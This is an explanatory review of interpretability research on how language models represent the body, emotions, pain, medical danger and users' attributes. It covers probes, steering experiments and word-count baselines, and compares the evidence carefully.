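A rating question mentions the body. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested whether models also draw on experience when the question doesn't mention the body. They repeated with 21 models two experiments in which people had listed properties of words.

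The first used 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave "sympathy" as an example, with the properties "hug, friends, joy, sun". A hug is something people feel and do, so it counts as sensorimotor. Friends are social, joy is an internal state, and the sun is only a verbal association. The models listed four properties for each noun, and another language model sorted them into these categories. For each category, Chlapanis and colleagues correlated how often people and models used it across the nouns, then averaged the results:

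score = (r for sensorimotor + r for internal + r for social + r for verbal) / 4

To score well, a model has to connect bodily experience with the same nouns as people do. Llama 3.1 70B scored highest, at 0.375, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In the second experiment, which used 235 abstract words and different categories, the best model scored 0.37. The human ceiling, calculated from individual participants' answers, was 0.92.

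The models named more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did. In the first experiment, internal states made up 32.5 percent of the properties people listed, but only 8 to 14 percent of those listed by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Verbal associations made up 26 percent of people's lists and 45 to 48 percent of the models'. The models listed sensorimotor properties about as often as people did, but for different nouns. The "internal state" category covers motivation, emotion and will more than hunger or pain, so the gap in internal states concerns minds more than bodies.

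Chlapanis and colleagues then asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, using a scale from 1 to 7 to show how much they agreed with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The best overall correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.87.

| Model | Property lists | Ratings, overall | Ratings, senses | Ratings, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
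| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.49 |

The rating task included concrete nouns, which might have made it easier. But the contrast remained when the researchers compared only the 93 nouns and three categories that the two tasks shared. On average, the models reached 78 percent of the human ceiling when rating and 32 percent when listing.

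The ratings also update Xu and colleagues' findings. Larger models now rate words for the senses about as well as they rate them for emotion and thought. They are still weak at rating words for movement, and larger models in the same family were not reliably better at it. But the two studies used different words and questions, and the newer one had only one question about movement and none about particular body parts. The newer study also found no evidence that images help. At both sizes tested, the text-only version of Qwen3 gave more human-like ratings than the version that handles images.

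### Why the lists differ

"Judge" and "law" are valid answers for "justice", but a model that lists them may have treated the task as a request for a definition, whereas people wrote down whatever came to mind. Chlapanis and colleagues tested this by telling three models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of. Two improved slightly, but none scored above 0.34. All three did worse when told to recall personal experiences of the concept. Even when asked for up to 12 properties instead of four, models mentioned internal states about half as often as people did, or less.

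Training models to act as assistants accounts for part of the gap. In the same format, Qwen3 8B's score fell from 0.45 before that training to 0.36 after it, and Gemma 3 4B's fell from 0.41 to 0.37. Even before this training, both models listed far more verbal associations than people do.

The gap between models and people seems to exist for concrete words as well as abstract ones, though it is smaller. On 119 concrete nouns, the best model tested by Chlapanis and colleagues scored 0.53 against a human ceiling of 0.92. They nevertheless describe the gap as specific to abstract words.

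The difference between rating and listing would matter most when a task depends on the body but the request doesn't mention it. Suppose Marta asks for a sightseeing plan for her 80-year-old father. A model might answer correctly if asked whether he can walk for six hours without sitting down, but still plan a six-hour walking tour. *The Grounding Gap* doesn't test such requests. Sightseeing has more to do with tired legs than "stability" does, so the paper's listing task may understate how available bodily knowledge is.

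### Features for the senses and movement

Chlapanis and colleagues looked for the same knowledge in the dictionary features of two Gemma 3 models. To find candidate features, they collected sentences ending in each of 425 nouns, removed the noun, and recorded which features were active just before the noun would have appeared. They then prompted the models to list properties of the nouns from the rating task and checked whether each candidate's activity followed people's ratings.

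For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with the human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. The models had features that correlated with people's sensory ratings, even though the models' own sensory ratings were poor. Gemma 3 4B's were unrelated to people's, so this may be another case of information that can be read from the activations but is missing from the answer.

These correlations lack a word-vector baseline. Gupta and colleagues' predictor reduced squared error by about 46 percent using Word2Vec alone, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.68. The comparison is inexact because that predictor combined many numbers, while each Gemma feature is a single number, and the two studies used different ratings. Still, the features may contain no more information than can be learned from which words usually appear together.

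Some of the features seem to represent topics. One that followed the sensory ratings responds mostly to food, and one that followed the movement ratings responds to forceful or momentous events. A food feature helps predict which words people connect with taste, but it doesn't represent a person tasting something.

Steering modestly changed the kinds of properties that Gemma 3 4B listed. The researchers held the best feature for each group of dimensions at a high value while the model listed properties. The sensory feature raised the share of sensorimotor properties by 5.3 percentage points, and the movement feature by 4.7. The features for internal states and social life raised the shares of their own categories by 9.4 and 14.7 points. Chlapanis and colleagues treat this only as a check on what the features mean, and note that it doesn't make the lists human-like. A stronger test of whether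 the model uses these features would measure whether steering adds bodily properties to the nouns for which people list them.

### Drying your feet with a shirt

Knowing about bodies also involves knowing what people can do with the things around them, such as sit on a chair or climb a ladder. The psychologist James Gibson called these possibilities affordances. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that language models learn about affordances mostly because people write about them. Affordances that people rarely write about are harder for models to learn.

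Suppose Erik has been wading in a lake and wants to dry his feet. A model could suggest a towel because "towel" and "dry" often occur together. If he has no towel, he could use his shirt but not his glasses. "Shirt" is no more closely associated with drying than "glasses" is, so a model can't choose between them by word association. People can choose because they know that cloth soaks up water and wraps around a foot.

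In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) tested two word-vector methods of the time on contrasts of this kind. People found the distinction very easy, but the word vectors did not capture it. Glenberg and Robertson argued that symbols with no link to perception or action cannot, even in principle, capture the meaning of new situations.

*Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with neural language models. Only GPT-3 distinguished possible actions from impossible ones, and it accounted for one third of the effect this distinction had on people's judgments. *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (2019) had similarly concluded that earlier models learned only the associations people had explicitly written down.

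GPT-3's partial success is some evidence against the claim that models cannot learn this from text even in principle, since GPT-3 learned from text alone. Its training data may have included a description of someone drying their feet with a shirt, but the other models were also trained on text and failed. The two thirds that GPT-3 didn't capture is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-3 dates from 2020.

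A better test would change the story so that Erik's shirt is soaking wet or made of rubber. The word "shirt" would keep its associations, but the shirt could no longer dry his feet. Researchers could patch the activations at "shirt" from the wet version into the dry one and see whether the model now judges the plan to be silly. That would show whether the model represents this particular shirt's ability to dry Erik's feet.

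### Elbows, hips and knees

Yang and colleagues asked about the body itself in 200 of their 1,400 questions. One question is whether someone standing with their hands behind their back has their elbows above or below their hips. The elbows are above. People answered 90 percent of the body questions correctly. On a smaller test set, where guessing would give 25 percent, GPT-4o-mini got 48 percent right, and 65 percent after training on other questions from the collection.

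Another question was how the distance between the knee and the hip changes during a whipping motion of the leg. The distance stays the same because the thighbone connects the two joints, but no model got this right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that the distance shrinks as the leg bends. The model could almost certainly have named the thighbone if asked, so this looks like another failure to use available knowledge.

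The models did even worse on questions about rotating or cutting up letters and digits, so the difficulty is not specific to bodies and suggests a general weakness in spatial reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92 percent on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, and people scored 88 percent. Those questions involve comparing familiar things, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, and the answers often appear in writing. Across all the questions, the model scored 69 percent and people scored 86 percent.

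The strongest models in this comparison date from 2024, so newer ones may do much better. The questions also test only the models' answers, not how they reach them. A correct answer about elbows could come from a representation of an arm with a fixed length and a joint in the middle, or from a remembered description of a similar pose.

### Does it take a body?

Embodiment theorists hold that people understand words partly by re-enacting experience. On this view, someone who reads about drying feet with a shirt roughly simulates doing it, and can tell from that whether it would work. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022) reports Arthur Glenberg's argument that language models struggle with affordances, the actions an object makes possible, because they have only the statistics of words and no experience to re-enact.

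Research on people supports part of the theory. Körner, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, reviewed behavioural evidence that sensory and motor experience influences how people process language. *Influence of Object Affordance on Action Language Understanding* (2025) found that affordances help people understand sentences about actions by increasing the influence that a brain area involved in planning movements has on one that combines information from the senses. Xu and colleagues also cite evidence that damage to the motor cortex impairs the processing of action words. These findings are about how human brains process language, and they don't rule out gaining the same knowledge in another way.

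One reply is that writing already contains much of what bodies teach, because people with bodies produced it. Word2Vec has no senses, but its vectors predict much of how strongly people associate words with touch and taste. Qwen3 8B, which learned from text, rates how strongly words relate to each sense nearly as well as the largest models do. People born blind also learn a good deal about the appearance of things from what others tell them. Yang and colleagues note that this comparison is imperfect because blind people can still touch and hear. In one study, people born blind also had trouble sorting animals by colour.

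Learning this way is also inefficient. A toddler learns from a few spills that cloth soaks up water, while Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

Qwen3 8B's sensory ratings count against the embodiment theorists, but its movement ratings are the weakest, and movement is where those theorists would expect learning from text to fall short. Comparing models trained on different amounts of writing about movement could show whether the weakness comes from lacking a body or from lacking the right text. If training on dance manuals and physiotherapy notes closed the gap, the cause would have been a lack of such text.

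A model doesn't have to feel hunger to represent that Marta is hungry, just as a doctor can treat kidney stones without having had them. If we want to know how models represent other people's bodies, the more important limit of this evidence is that it concerns words and typical bodies. None of the studies here trains a probe to read whether a particular person is hungry, how tall they are or how much they can lift.

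A probe for relative height would be easy to design. A passage could say that Marta tried to reach a jar on the top shelf and went to look for a chair, and that Owen then took the jar down. The passages would never call anyone tall or short, and researchers would swap the names in half of them. To identify the taller person, the probe would have to detect height from what each person could do and match it to the right name. Researchers could then swap the two people's values along the probe's direction and ask the model who should change the light bulb.

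## Do models register what is happening to a person's body?

As with the climber's fall, two messages about taking headache tablets could be identical except for a number, but someone who has taken two is probably fine, while someone who has taken sixteen needs a hospital. General sensorimotor knowledge, such as how hunger feels or where elbows are, doesn't help a model distinguish these cases. The model has to infer the person's condition from the details of the case, and researchers can check whether its activations change when the condition does.

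In early work, researchers looked for a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, used pairs of everyday scenarios, such as a new toothbrush with soft bristles and one that hurts the speaker's gums. They ran the pairs through models that turn text into vectors and found the direction along which the differences within pairs varied most. They used labels only to decide which end of the direction was the pleasant one. In an OpenAI model, rankings along this direction matched people's judgments of which scenario was more pleasant for 73.7 percent of pairs. BERT-large, trained on thousands of labelled pairs, scored 74.6 percent. But the words "soft" and "hurt" are enough to settle the toothbrush pair, so a model could do well on examples like this without representing what is happening to the speaker's body.

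### How researchers built 171 emotion vectors

In the most detailed study of this kind, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude write 12 short stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. They told Claude never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym.

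The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Each emotion's vector is a difference between averages:

afraid vector = average for "afraid" stories − average for all emotions

They also ran emotionally neutral conversations through the model, found the directions that explained half the variation in the model's activations, and removed them from every vector. This made the vectors less sensitive to features of the text unrelated to emotion. To read an emotion at a token, they measured how closely the activation there lined up with that emotion's vector, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

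The vectors are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. One main axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and positions along it correlate at 0.81 with people's ratings. Another separates intense emotions from quiet ones, with a correlation of 0.66. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B before any training as an assistant and got a correlation of 0.72 for pleasantness. Much of this order is already present in Gemma's token embeddings, before the network's layers process them, with a correlation of 0.48. For intensity, the correlation was only 0.18 in the embeddings but rose to 0.67 in a later layer.

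The vectors could also reflect the vocabulary that stories about the same emotion share. Barenholtz tested this by averaging static word vectors over stories that another model had written under the same instructions. The averaged vectors distinguished each of 12 emotions from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

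### The same sentence with a different dose

To remove most of these clues, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages that differed only in a number. In one set, a user has just taken Tylenol, a common painkiller, for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes. The researchers measured the vectors' activity at the last token before Claude's reply. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that "afraid" became more active and "calm" less active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels. Cases like this can't be tested with averaged word vectors, and Barenholtz counts them among the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

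A second message separates the danger from the user's mood. The user feels "really great", has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, is free of pain and wants help getting more. The first dose is safe and the second could kill. Sofroniew and colleagues followed the difference between the two versions through the network:

1. At the digit that differs, the early layers show no clear pattern. Neither a 1 nor an 8 has much emotional meaning by itself.
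2. In later layers, "terrified" is more active for 8,000 mg while the model is still processing the user's message. The researchers' explanation is that the model has by then combined the dose with the rest of the sentence.
3. The difference peaks at the last token before the reply, again in the late layers.

The pattern was different when the changed word was emotional. In another message, a user says that a marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then describes the same anniversary party. The early layers already differed at the word "good" or "hard", and the late layers carried the difference into the identical words about the party. Negation also took several layers to register. An emotion's vector was active in early layers whether the user was feeling the emotion or "not feeling" it, but by the late layers it had dropped to near zero when the user was "not feeling"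 it. Early layers seem to respond to the emotional meaning of individual words, and later layers to what the words mean together.

Both users in the Tylenol messages are delighted, so the two messages should produce the same activations if the vectors only recorded how users say they feel. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the rise in the "terrified" vector during the user's message reflects the model's assessment of the situation, which here is the opposite of the user's own.

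### What else could explain the fear

The vectors also reflect the reply the model is about to write. In a test with eight other messages, the emotions at the last token before the reply correlated at 0.87 with the emotions in the reply, while those at the end of the user's message correlated at 0.59. An overdose calls for an alarmed answer, so the peak just before the reply may largely reflect the tone of that answer. The tone of the answer explains the earlier rise less well, although the model could start preparing its answer while processing the message.

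The model may also have learned which doses tend to come with warnings. Articles about overdoses mention large amounts of Tylenol alongside liver failure and poison hotlines. A model that predicted alarmed writing after this drug and number would show the same rise in fear without representing a liver. It would need to have learned associations with combinations of words, because the 8 means nothing until the model connects it with the drug.

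Keeping the dose the same while changing its effect on the body would help separate these explanations. An adult can safely take 1,000 mg, but a small baby can't. Taking 8,000 mg over four days is ordinary, and pouring it down the sink harms nobody. Some of these cases have their own published warnings, so combinations that people rarely write about would be the most informative. For example, a message could give the patient's weight in one sentence and the number of tablets several sentences later. If "afraid" rose and fell with the danger across many such cases, learned warnings would be a much less likely explanation.

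Even then, the vector would measure fear, not injury. The researchers derived it from stories on 100 different topics, and they give a break-in as another situation that should activate it. High activation therefore doesn't show whether the model has identified a threat to the user's liver or has only registered that something is badly wrong.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the vectors are better described as representations of emotion concepts than as emotions. Emotions in people and animals also reorganise attention, speed up decisions and prepare the body to act, and Goldenberg and Gross see no sign of this in Claude. But they accept that the model seems to evaluate a situation and represent its emotional significance. This is the part that matters for the dose test, because a model can represent that somebody is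 in danger without being afraid.

Steering with these vectors can change how Claude treats a user who may be unwell. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude was politely sceptical. When the researchers strengthened "loving", Claude suggested that the user might be painting "with extraordinary intuition", and when they suppressed "calm", it told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately. The dose case needs a narrower experiment, in which researchers hold "afraid" at the level it had for 1,000 mg while Claude answers the 8,000 mg message. If the warning disappeared, Claude's assessment of the danger would have passed the use test.

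### Emotions that last only for the passage

The emotion vectors change with the text, even though an overdose stays dangerous after the conversation has moved on. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as "local" because they encode the emotion most relevant to the current words and those about to follow. When Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions and may return to tracking the assistant's at the end.

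Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a more lasting record of characters' emotions. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters sometimes hid their emotions or talked about something unrelated. The probe picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded only weakly, and its strongest responses were to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They found no lasting emotional state for any character, including the assistant, though one may exist in a form that their probes miss.

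The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when a later word refers to that person. In 16 short scenarios, two people felt different emotions and a later sentence mentioned them both. When a word such as "her" referred to a calm friend, the signal for "calm" was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the signal for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model therefore linked the emotion to the correct person, as the binding test requires.

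A practical weakness of retrieval is that something has to prompt it. If Marta mentions a broken wrist and asks for a bread recipe ten messages later, attention can still reach the earlier mention, but nothing in her request refers to it.

### One code for the speaker, another for the listener

Unlike a user's age or gender, an emotion can change from one message to the next, and the user and the assistant may have different ones. To find out how Claude distinguishes the two speakers' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. They built separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during the user's turns and during the assistant's turns.

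The emotion vectors for the person speaking were almost the same whether that person was the user or the assistant. The vectors for the other person were also similar in both cases. The speaker's vectors were nearly at right angles to the other person's, so the model encodes the two people's emotions separately. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers replaced the user and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

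Claude therefore seems to reuse the same two codes for any pair of characters, with neither reserved for the human user. When Claude begins replying to a frightened user, its representation of the user's fear moves from the present-speaker code to the other-speaker code. The other-speaker code also seems to include something of how the present speaker might react, as well as what the other person feels.

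### Whose pain?

Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotions rather than hunger, fatigue or physical soreness, because assistants express emotions far more often. They presume that models represent such bodily states and note that the same method could extract many of them.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) studied pain more closely in *The Pain Axis*, using 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 sentences ending in "I feel:". Half were about pain, defined broadly to include grief, humiliation and moral injury, and the rest covered fear, anger, neutral events and painless sensations such as the weight of a heavy blanket. They took the difference between the average activations for the two halves as a pain direction, which separated the halves with an AUC of at least 0.93 in every model. Existing dictionary features labelled "pain and suffering" were less useful and often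 encoded something else.

One control set described injuries that didn't hurt. These sentences scored between −0.4 and 0.3 on a standardised scale where painful sentences averaged about 0.7 to 0.9, though they still scored above all the other controls. The direction therefore responds mainly to pain and only slightly to injury. Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors also gave painless injuries low scores and separated the main sets with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. But the word vectors were poor at distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which all 25 language models could do.

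In conversations, scores on the direction were unexpectedly lowest when the user was in physical pain. Tagliabue and colleagues measured it just before the model's reply in 420 short exchanges of 21 kinds, and standardised the scores so that each model's average was 0. Exchanges in which the user mistreated the model, for example by insulting it, averaged 0.43, while those in which the user was suffering averaged −0.60. Exchanges with users in physical pain, from causes such as a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone, scored −1.43, which was lower than casual chat. Scores on the directions for fear and negative emotion, by contrast, rose when users were suffering.

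The speaker codes suggest an explanation. If the pain direction mostly tracks the current speaker, it should be low just before the assistant replies, even if the model has registered the user's broken arm. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate the model's own pain from the current speaker's. When they tested sentences about other people, the signal was weaker but still separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. Researchers could test whether the model encodes the user's injury at this point by building a second direction for the other speaker's pain, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for emotions.

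The pain direction is also only loosely linked to bodies. When the researchers added it to activations while the models continued neutral sentences, the models wrote about worthlessness, failure and rejection, and hardly ever about a body.

### From symptoms to an illness the text never names

Doctors often infer an illness from its symptoms and then check for another symptom it would cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku follows similar steps in a case about a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked for one other symptom to check, the model most often answers visual disturbances or protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentions.

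Features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activate features for pre-eclampsia, which then activate features for its other signs. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, an alternative diagnosis, are also active. When researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the features for its other signs switched off, and the model's most likely answer became loss of appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease.

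The model's representation of pre-eclampsia therefore passes the use test. It is also much more specific than the representation of fear, because it combines several facts about one patient into a condition that predicts something else about her body. But many medical texts list these symptoms beside "pre-eclampsia", so the model could have learned the links between the words without learning what the illness does to blood vessels or the liver.

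A second case is less convincing. A 45-year-old man has growing fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure receive input from his symptoms. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart that often causes chest pain, also contribute to the answer but receive little input from them. The model may have weighed the two conditions against each other, or it may ask about chest pain whenever a case involves the heart.

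*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) gives rough maps of where five models store patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. In Llama 3.3 70B, most of this knowledge was in the first half of the layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the response to the overdose appeared only in later layers. A model might identify the drug and dose first and then work out the consequences, but comparing two models can't establish that.

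### Hazards the model leaves out of its answer

A model may also encode a danger to a patient without warning anyone. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had classed as hazardous. The hazards included overdoses, severe allergic reactions and heart emergencies. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, but the model's answers flagged only 45 percent of the hazardous cases.

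The true gap between what the probe detects and what the model flags is probably smaller than these scores suggest. Doctors had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for research, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were messages from real patient encounters. A probe that detected only whether a case was real would have an AUC of about 0.83. The two scores also aren't directly comparable, because the AUC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones, while the 45 percent depends on how readily the model raises an alarm. The researchers counted a hazard as flagged only if the answer contained one of a set of emergency keywords, so they may have missed warnings that were phrased differently.

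Basu and colleagues tried to correct the missed hazards by adding to the model's activations a direction that separated caught hazards from missed ones. At high strength, this corrected 24 percent of the misses but spoiled 6 percent of the correct warnings. At a lower strength, it did no better than a random direction. Strengthening dictionary features associated with hazards changed none of the outcomes. Some of the information can therefore affect the answer, but these interventions left most of the misses uncorrected.

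### Predicting who will die

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, tested whether a model could predict which cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. The study covered 14,164 patient records across 11 types of cancer, and 16 percent of the patients died within the 90 days. Qwen3-8B read each patient's discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay.

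A linear probe on the final layer had an average AUC of 0.868 on held-out patients, compared with 0.858 for the model's own answer. The researchers also trained two predictors without using the model's activations, one on weighted word counts and the other on vectors from a separate text-embedding model.

| Compared with | Probe's advantage in AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B's own answer | 0.011 | 0.004 to 0.017 |
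| Weighted word counts | 0.025 | 0.015 to 0.035 |
| Text-embedding vectors | 0.006 | −0.004 to 0.015 |

The probe does slightly better than word counts. It closes about a sixth of the gap between their score and a perfect score of 1, or somewhat more if the best achievable score is below 1. It has no clear advantage over the embedding vectors. It also adds little to the model's own answer, so in this task that answer contains nearly all the relevant information that a probe can find.

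Some summaries nearly reveal the outcome. Of the 176 test patients discharged to a hospice, 149 died within 90 days. Without these patients, the AUC of the model's answer fell from 0.858 to 0.840, and the probe still scored slightly higher. These scores also measure only how well the model ranks patients by risk. The share of patients it predicted would die was 69 percent with one wording of the question and 36 percent with another.

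The model's prediction for one patient also depended on what had happened to others. Zhan and colleagues showed it the summaries and outcomes of five earlier patients before the patient in question. The more of the five had died, the more the model leaned towards predicting death, even when the researchers chose the five at random. Its ranking of patients got worse whether the five were random or similar to the patient. In a separate development set, adding five similar patients lowered the AUC of the model's answer from 0.846 to 0.795, but lowered that of a probe on its activations only from 0.860 to 0.845. The activations still contained most of the information about the patient, but the model gave too much weight to other people's deaths when it answered.

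Discharge summaries also contain the judgement of doctors who have examined the patient, so a model could rank patients fairly well by how worried their doctors sound. The user who feels great after 8,000 mg of Tylenol hasn't seen a doctor and doesn't sound worried.

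## What do models represent about the user they are talking to?

The safe dose of Tylenol depends partly on a person's age and size, which a chatbot usually has to infer from what the person types. Researchers have looked for the user's age in a model's activations, but they have studied social categories far more than size or health.

Most of this work builds on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, by Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues (2024). To show people what a chatbot assumes about them, they built linear probes in Llama-2-Chat-13B for four attributes of the user (age, gender, education and socioeconomic status). For each attribute, they used between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played users with a given attribute.

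They trained two probes for each attribute. For the "reading" probe, they ended the conversation with words such as "I think the age of this user is" and took the activation at that point. These probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time. The "control" probe used the activation at the end of the user's message, without the added words, and was right 91 to 96 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues then used the control probes for steering:

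steered activation = activation + N × (probe weights for the chosen group)

N sets the strength of the edit, which the researchers applied in several layers. Steering changed the chatbot's replies. For instance, if someone asked for holiday ideas, steering towards high socioeconomic status would probably make the suggestions more expensive.

### Word counts score as high as the probes

A model told to play a pensioner will probably mention retirement, so the wording of a role-played conversation may reveal the assigned trait. Garg measured how much it reveals, using a simple predictor based only on weighted counts of words, word pairs and short runs of letters. The "new source" column gives the predictor's results when Garg trained it on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on the Llama-2-Chat ones.

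| Attribute | Guessing | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone, new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

All four reading probes fall within the margin of error of the wording score, and all four control probes fall below it. The predictor did about as well when given only the user's side of the conversation, so it doesn't depend on the chatbot's replies.

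Wording alone already scores so high that a probe has almost no room to do better. A probe would score about 98 percent on age whether the model had an excellent representation of its user or merely carried forward the words "retirement" and "grandchildren". Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user representation. A better test would use conversations from a new source. Wording alone drops to 76 percent there for gender (last column), so a probe that stayed above 90 percent would be detecting something that the word counts miss. The published probes were trained on both sources together, so it is still unknown whether they would stay that accurate.

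*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) raises the related objection that the role-played conversations convey the user's identity mainly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote them. A probe trained on such data can't show whether the probed model encodes who the user is or only which stereotypes the conversation fits.

### Owning a Rolls-Royce

Viégas (2024), one of Chen's co-authors, raised the same problem in a colloquium talk, asking whether the probes had found "a world model or a word model". Given the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the socioeconomic probe predicts that the user is wealthy. The prediction is reasonable, but it could be based on the user's circumstances or on the name of an expensive car. Testing the probe on "I wash Rolls-Royces for a living" would help to separate the two, because the message still names the car but the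 user is probably not rich.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar probes for age in Llama-3.2 3B. The probes classify a user who likes dinosaurs and candy as a child, and one who wants ideas for retirement as an older adult. Removing parts of the input showed that these readings depended on nouns typical of an age group.

The post also tested what happens when a different person takes over the keyboard. If the conversation announced the change, the probe's reading switched to the new user's age group immediately. Otherwise, the post reports, the switch usually took about one turn. The immediate switch is some evidence that the model encodes the person now typing, since a running tally of topics would still include the previous user's messages. But quick updating is a problem when the user hasn't changed. If a 70-year-old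 grandmother asks about dinosaurs for her grandson, a model that represents her as a person with a lifespan should not lower its estimate of her age by 60 years in one message.

### What steering can and can't settle

Word counts can't explain the steering results, because the replies change when researchers change the activations and leave the user's words the same. The direction therefore passes the use test, but what it represents is still unclear. Adding the "high socioeconomic status" direction might make the model treat the user as rich, or it might make expensive things more likely to appear in any text, regardless of who the text is about.

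*Reading Between the Prompts* includes a result that favours a third possibility, at least for strong edits, which is that the edit mostly makes the model write one word. As the researchers increased N, the replies mentioned the group more and more, until they consisted of nothing else. The paper's probes, like the reading probes, use activations from just after "I think the race of this user is", where the model is about to name a group. The control probes are less open to this objection because they use activations from the end of an ordinary message.

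A sharper test would check whether the model applies the steered attribute specifically to the user. Suppose a user asks for a birthday present for her grandfather while researchers steer the model towards treating her as a child. If the direction encodes the user's age, the reply should use simpler language and suggest something she could make or afford, but the present should still suit an old man. If the model suggests a toy dinosaur for him, the direction probably encodes childhood as a theme.

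### Miso soup and a stated identity

Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates to separate stated identity from stereotype. Each simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and then made six rounds of small talk about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, such as bread, and others were stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian users and beer with men. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

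The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions and included a "no information" option. Miso soup therefore never appeared in the training data, and a probe could not have learned to associate it with a label. This design is stronger than training and testing on the same kind of conversation.

When users stated who they were and then talked about neutral topics, the models largely kept the information. The probes on Llama stayed above 90 percent accuracy to the end of the conversation, but the age probe on OLMo fell to 67 percent.

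When users said nothing about themselves, the models inferred who they were from stereotypes. In conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent in neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. When a user asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of answers. The inference was more apparent in their responses to indirect requests. After one conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival of their own culture, with Korean street food and K-pop.

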